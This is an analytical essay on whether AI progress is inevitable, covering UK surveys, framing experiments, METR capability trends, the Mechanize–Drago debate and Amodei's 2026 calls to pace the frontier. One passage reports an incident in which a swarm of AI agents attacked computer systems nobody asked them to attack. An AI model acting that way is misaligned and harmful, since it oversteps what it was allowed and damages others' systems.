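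People in Britain seem both resigned to AI and resistant to it. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports a June survey of 2,055 UK adults, in which 42 percent said they deliberately limited their use of AI and 70 percent said it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to it. The same person can give both answers, because someone who stops using chatbots may still have an employer or a phone company that uses AI.

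In *Down with AI doom*, Kate Devlin (2026), who co-wrote the King's report, argues that a feeling of powerlessness is feeding resentment towards technology companies, and she urges people to push back together. If she is right, telling people they have no choice could provoke the resistance it is supposed to prevent. But the survey doesn't establish that link. People most often said they limited their use because of concerns about privacy, security and compliance (29 percent) or because they preferred their current way of working (22 percent).

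King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that nearly six in ten Britons agreed with Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Most of the public was also worried about AI's economic effects.

### The nearest experiments

Unlike surveys, an experiment could show what people would want if they had never heard that AI was inevitable, because researchers would decide at random who hears the claim.

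Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, tested a related claim on about 500 Americans with management experience. Each considered two business cases, one about using AI to hire staff and one about using it to approve loans. Before the second case, a third read an op-ed arguing that nobody can fully rid AI of bias, another third read that algorithms may still be less biased than people, and the rest read nothing.

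The op-ed that called bias unavoidable lowered managers' recommendations to adopt AI by 0.28 standard deviations, a modest effect, while the op-ed comparing algorithms with people raised them by 0.19. On some measures, managers who read the fatalistic op-ed were also less interested in checking how the existing human process performed. This looks like foreclosure, although the option these managers dismissed was AI.

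Telling managers that something is unavoidable can change what they recommend, at least in a hypothetical case. But in the study by Cowgill and colleagues, the unavoidable thing was a product's defect, which managers can avoid by not buying the product. Managers who hear that every competitor will adopt AI can't prevent that by declining to buy it. The two op-eds also differed in much more than their fatalism, so the researchers cannot attribute the effect to the word "unavoidable" or any other single feature.

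An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closer to testing a claim about AI's arrival. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the experiment, which involved 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs in a wide range of professions, each with a different arrival date (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group received no date. The forecasts hardly changed people's support for policies such as retraining and a universal basic income. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing jobs, perhaps because people found it more believable.

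This is evidence against the idea that people change their politics whenever someone tells them that AI is coming soon. It is weaker evidence about the effect of hearing that message for years, because one short text adds little to what participants, including the control group, had already read in the news.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) examined whether different wording can give people a sense of control. In interviews and focus groups, some participants first argued that AI could one day "take over". After reading that AI has no human awareness or consciousness, they began to talk about it as a technology that people can direct. There was no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much participants were following the researchers' lead. The FrameWorks Institute also ran survey experiments with control groups, involving 7,867 adults in 2022 and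 2023. Explaining how much human work goes into AI made people less likely to think that it runs without humans. However, someone can know that engineers build AI and still believe that nobody will stop them.

Cowgill and colleagues varied what managers read about bias, and Menon and Zhang varied the date given for AI's arrival. Neither team varied whether people were told that AI itself was inevitable. If anyone has run that experiment, it is not well known.

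An experiment to test how the claim that AI is inevitable affects behaviour would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give everyone the same forecast of what AI will be able to do, then tell one randomly chosen group that this will happen whatever anyone decides and another that it depends on what governments and companies choose. They could then record who signs a petition or, in a study of firms, who buys an AI tool. If the forecasts differed, the inevitability message might have an effect only because it made AI sound more capable. The researchers should also ask participants what they expect others to do, since a firm waiting for its competitors may respond very differently from one that has already decided.

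### When a change becomes a fact

People may come to accept a change mainly because it has happened. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin compared attitudes just before and after three changes took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably once it was in force. After Ontario banned smoking in certain public places, smokers recalled smoking less in those places than they had reported before the ban. Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably in the days after his inauguration than in the days before.

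In all three cases the change was public knowledge beforehand, but attitudes still shifted when it arrived. If AI works the same way, employers will win more acceptance by installing a tool than by repeatedly announcing that it is inevitable. Such announcements could still matter indirectly, by persuading employers to install the tool.

But the changes Laurin studied each took effect on a known day, and the people affected could not easily opt out. AI is spreading gradually, and people can still refuse some uses of it. So far, familiarity does not seem to have made it more popular in Britain. King's College London found that the share of UK adults who think AI has more risks than benefits rose from 48 to 52 percent between October 2023 and June 2026.

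## The reply that the trend is real, and the critics' answer

People who call AI inevitable can point out that AI systems have improved faster than most forecasters expected.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks this with a measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model succeeds at half of the time. The longest horizon on METR's original chart doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a single new model raised the longest horizon from about five hours to about 12 early in 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities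 are improving rapidly*. They found that models were still improving fast but were getting harder to measure.

METR's exact time horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that they could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, but that this barely changed the doubling time. AI does worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

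AI may handle much shorter tasks in the workplace than tests suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's work with what OpenAI and Google report about AI on their own staff's tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected task length is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure has been growing more slowly than the projections. An employer therefore can't use METR's chart to tell when AI will be able to replace a department.

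### Whose forecasts came closest

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were among the least accurate. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

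Todd argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has some stake in finding that progress was fast. But he also reports his own forecasting errors. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and the score reached 94 percent by September.

This record is evidence against dismissing the industry's forecasts as hype. People with a commercial interest in AI predicted what it would be able to do in the next year or two more accurately than most people without one. Their accuracy about capabilities, such as performance on a mathematics test, doesn't show that they are right about other things, such as how many lawyers a firm will need. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he finds that there hasn't been one.

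A steep trend does not show that nobody could change it. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about a thousand reactors by 2000, but it ended up with roughly a hundred. Costs rose, demand for electricity grew more slowly than planners had assumed, and regulators and protesters made building harder. METR's trend comes from models built while companies were investing heavily in them, so it is a good guide to what happens if that investment continues.

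Some of the people most impressed by the trend also say it could be stopped. In November METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this to mean that AI might be less than a year from improving itself without human help, but he added, "We could stop the labs. The labs could choose to stop."

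The industry's good forecasting record is also partly circular. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference in October 2025 that the leading laboratories were "putting our money down on this prediction", with tens of billions of dollars going into infrastructure that year and hundreds of billions to follow. That money buys the computing power that makes the prediction come true. As with the consultant who correctly forecast 90 adopters among 100 firms, the forecast's accuracy doesn't settle whether a different forecast could also have come true.

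### Is "hype" the wrong complaint?

Clark (2025) expects extremely fast progress and still thinks the public should have a say. In the speech that appears in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and said he saw no technical obstacles ahead. He also said the rest of the world deserves a vote, and told his audience to force companies like his to publish data on jobs and child safety.

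The two halves of Clark's speech are in tension. Calling AI a creature makes it sound like something that has arrived and that people must now live with, whereas voters can regulate a machine that a company sells. But Clark also says that people made it and that it will keep growing "as long as we give it the resources it needs", a condition people could decline to meet.

Some of the industry's opponents attack the word "hype" more sharply. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer define hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't. They agree that there is plenty of it, but think that critics who concentrate on exposing it miss what AI does to people even when it works badly. An employer who wants to hold down wages can use software that is somewhat worse than the staff but much cheaper. Cheap furniture and fast fashion similarly took over much of their markets without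 matching the quality of what they replaced.

On this view, "AI will replace you" serves as advertising to investors and as a threat to workers. Blix and Glimmer compare it to the meetings at which managers warn staff that a union would bankrupt the firm. The prediction could plausibly change behaviour before it comes true, since a worker who expects to be replaced may not ask for a raise, but they offer no wage data to show that this has happened. They also assumed that AI was likely to produce cheap, mediocre output and unlikely to bring full automation, which looks less safe now than when they wrote it. Their main advice, that critics should object to harms such as surveillance and low pay instead of arguing that AI doesn't work, has aged better, because each improvement in the models undermines that argument and gives critics of those harms more to object to.

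### The case that the future is already written

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil are the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the entire economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they make about the boldest case for inevitability in print. They hold that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses. They compare trying to steer technology to putting barriers in a stream, which will reach the valley floor anyway. They defend nearly every meaning of "AI is inevitable", including the claim that AI will replace workers and not just assist them.

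In *Technocalvinism*, Drago answers them point by point. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved.

Barnett and colleagues point out that inventors often reach the same result independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues conclude that technologies appear soon after their prerequisites do, and add that OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years after the necessary computing power became available.

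Drago accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones, but says that people can choose which of the possible inventions to work on. For example, nobody has to make bigger arrows before making bigger shields. He also argues that people's choices made AI arrive sooner: Google published the research behind today's language models when it could have kept it secret, and donors who expected no return funded OpenAI.

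The aluminium story is good evidence that stopping Hall would not have stopped the invention, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if nobody had wanted to buy aluminium or both governments had banned smelting it. Drago's examples have a similar weakness, because another company might have published the same research a year or two later.

The founders of Mechanize also argue that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and standing armies. The founders apply this reasoning to AI and argue that full automation will beat AI that assists workers. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms unattended.

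Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals, but he points out that people can push carts. A determinist can answer that the Aztecs were merely late, since Mexico City has plenty of wheels today. Drago objects that no evidence could count against a theory that allows this much time. A theory about the next five hundred years would also be of little use to anyone making decisions about AI, who needs to know about the next ten.

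He is less convincing on robots and vacuum cleaners. He hopes that tools for helping people will attract more customers and so improve faster than tools for replacing them. He also relied partly on the poor quality of AI agents in 2025, and agents have since become much better. He admits that he can't guarantee his approach will work, and says Mechanize can't either.

The last part of the argument is that people cannot forgo a technology that gives whoever adopts it a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. Drago responds with the example of renewable energy, which governments subsidised until it could compete with coal and oil. This shows that public money can create an alternative to a technology that seemed to have none, but it doesn't show anyone giving up a decisive advantage, since countries went on burning coal and oil in the meantime.

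Kulveit objects on different grounds in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, arguing that humanity coordinates badly now but could improve, and that a civilisation that acted more deliberately could choose its technologies. That is possible, but it doesn't help much if the important decisions about AI come before the improvement.

### Who is recruiting whom

Mechanize sells what AI companies need for automation. Its *How to fully automate software engineering* predicts a shortage of realistic environments in which models can practise, and says the company aims to remove that shortage to speed up full automation. The essay on inevitability ends by inviting readers to "accelerate the inevitable" and announcing that the company is hiring software engineers.

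Drago charges that the argument's purpose is to let engineers take jobs in AI without feeling responsible for the result. Few people can push AI forward, they are expensive, and a company that wants to hire them needs them to believe that automation will happen with or without their help.

The charge explains why Mechanize would publish such an essay, but it does not rebut the examples of aluminium and the telephone. Drago goes too far when he says that people who truly believed in inevitability would not need to do anything. Barnett and colleagues say openly that the remaining choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it, and someone who expects a good outcome can sensibly want it sooner.

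But if engineers can bring automation forward by joining Mechanize, they can also delay it by staying away, and a few years' difference could matter a great deal to people who are about to lose their jobs. Barnett himself, in an earlier article that Drago quotes, guessed that there was about a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years. He thinks people could live on investments or public support instead, but a government would need time to arrange that.

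Drago also has a business interest. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building AI models tailored to individual users, and he urges talented people to work on that kind of technology. He gains if engineers think the future is still undecided, much as Mechanize gains from the opposite belief.

### Technologies that people gave up

Barnett and colleagues think people can easily refuse a technology when it has good substitutes, as nuclear power did. Drago objects that this makes their position impossible to refute, because they can say of any abandoned technology that its advantage must not have been decisive. Asking how large the advantage looked before people abandoned the technology avoids this problem.

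Mechanize's founders concede that human reproductive cloning is an awkward case for their argument. Scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep in 1997 and monkeys in 2018. Many countries prohibit cloning human babies, and nobody has credibly shown that they have produced one. The founders answer that a clone would take decades to give anyone a competitive edge, which seems right. A government that cloned its best physicist would have to wait for the clone to grow up. AI pays its owners much sooner, so cloning is a poor guide to whether companies would give AI up.

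Blinding laser weapons are a closer comparison, because armies had a use for them. In 1995 governments agreed to a protocol banning the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had deployed them on a large scale. But armies had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy, and the protocol still let them use lasers for aiming and measuring distance. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on one especially repugnant use, which governments might well achieve while the general technology kept advancing.

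Both sides cite nuclear weapons. Barnett and colleagues treat them as the real test, since nothing else could do what they did and several countries built them despite efforts to stop the spread. Advocates of restraint reply that most countries never built them. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it now. South Africa built a small arsenal and dismantled it, and Germany and Japan could have built one but did not. However, many of the countries that abstained had American protection, and the main nuclear powers have all kept their weapons.

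A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track. The most advanced AI similarly needs specialised chips and enormous data centres, which are also hard to hide. But a finished model is a file that a thief can copy. It also earns money, so restricting AI would mean persuading shareholders to give up revenue, which limiting warheads did not require.

None of these cases involves a society giving up something as widely useful and profitable as AI, so there is no close precedent for the whole world renouncing AI for good. But there are precedents for banning a particular use of a technology, limiting who has it and delaying it, and Barnett and colleagues themselves allow that delay and regulation may be possible.

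Most critics of inevitability stop short of rejecting AI altogether. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining*, the 2025 work that discussed the fear of being left behind, names four responses to AI in its title. A town that fights a data centre is resisting, and a writer who won't use a chatbot is refusing. Drago wants the technology to be built, but wants to reclaim and reimagine it. Evidence that the world can't refuse AI altogether therefore does little to weaken the case for the other three responses.

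### Amodei's three positions in one year

Anthropic's Dario Amodei moved from one side to the other during 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models.

He gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian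 states. He argued that a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. But he also wrote that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI. He announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into better ones.

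The delay by itself will probably achieve very little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, but thought this slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. In the group's model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period in which AI takes over that research.

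A believer in inevitability can fairly say that Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, was alarmed enough to ask for a slowdown and gained the world less than a week. But that figure covers only one company's training schedule. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland wants much more than that, starting with negotiations with China and a pause in AI research, so he plainly doesn't read his own figure as proof that nothing can be done.

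In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow down together. Critics can fairly cite the statement and Amodei's change of mind as evidence that "untenable" described a lack of agreements and institutions, which people can try to build. They can't yet claim that anyone will succeed. Amodei hoped in September for an extra year or two, but nothing he has announced would gain nearly that much time.

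Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable but objects to Amodei setting the pace. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks each of the September proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had compared his outside evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires them to, and that evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, and may hope for a job there, will not restrain it for long.

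In November Amodei called for legislation, including a government power to block the training or release of dangerous models. This meets part of the objection, but it leaves Anthropic with a large role in drafting the rules. Investors did not seem to fear the slower pace. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news.
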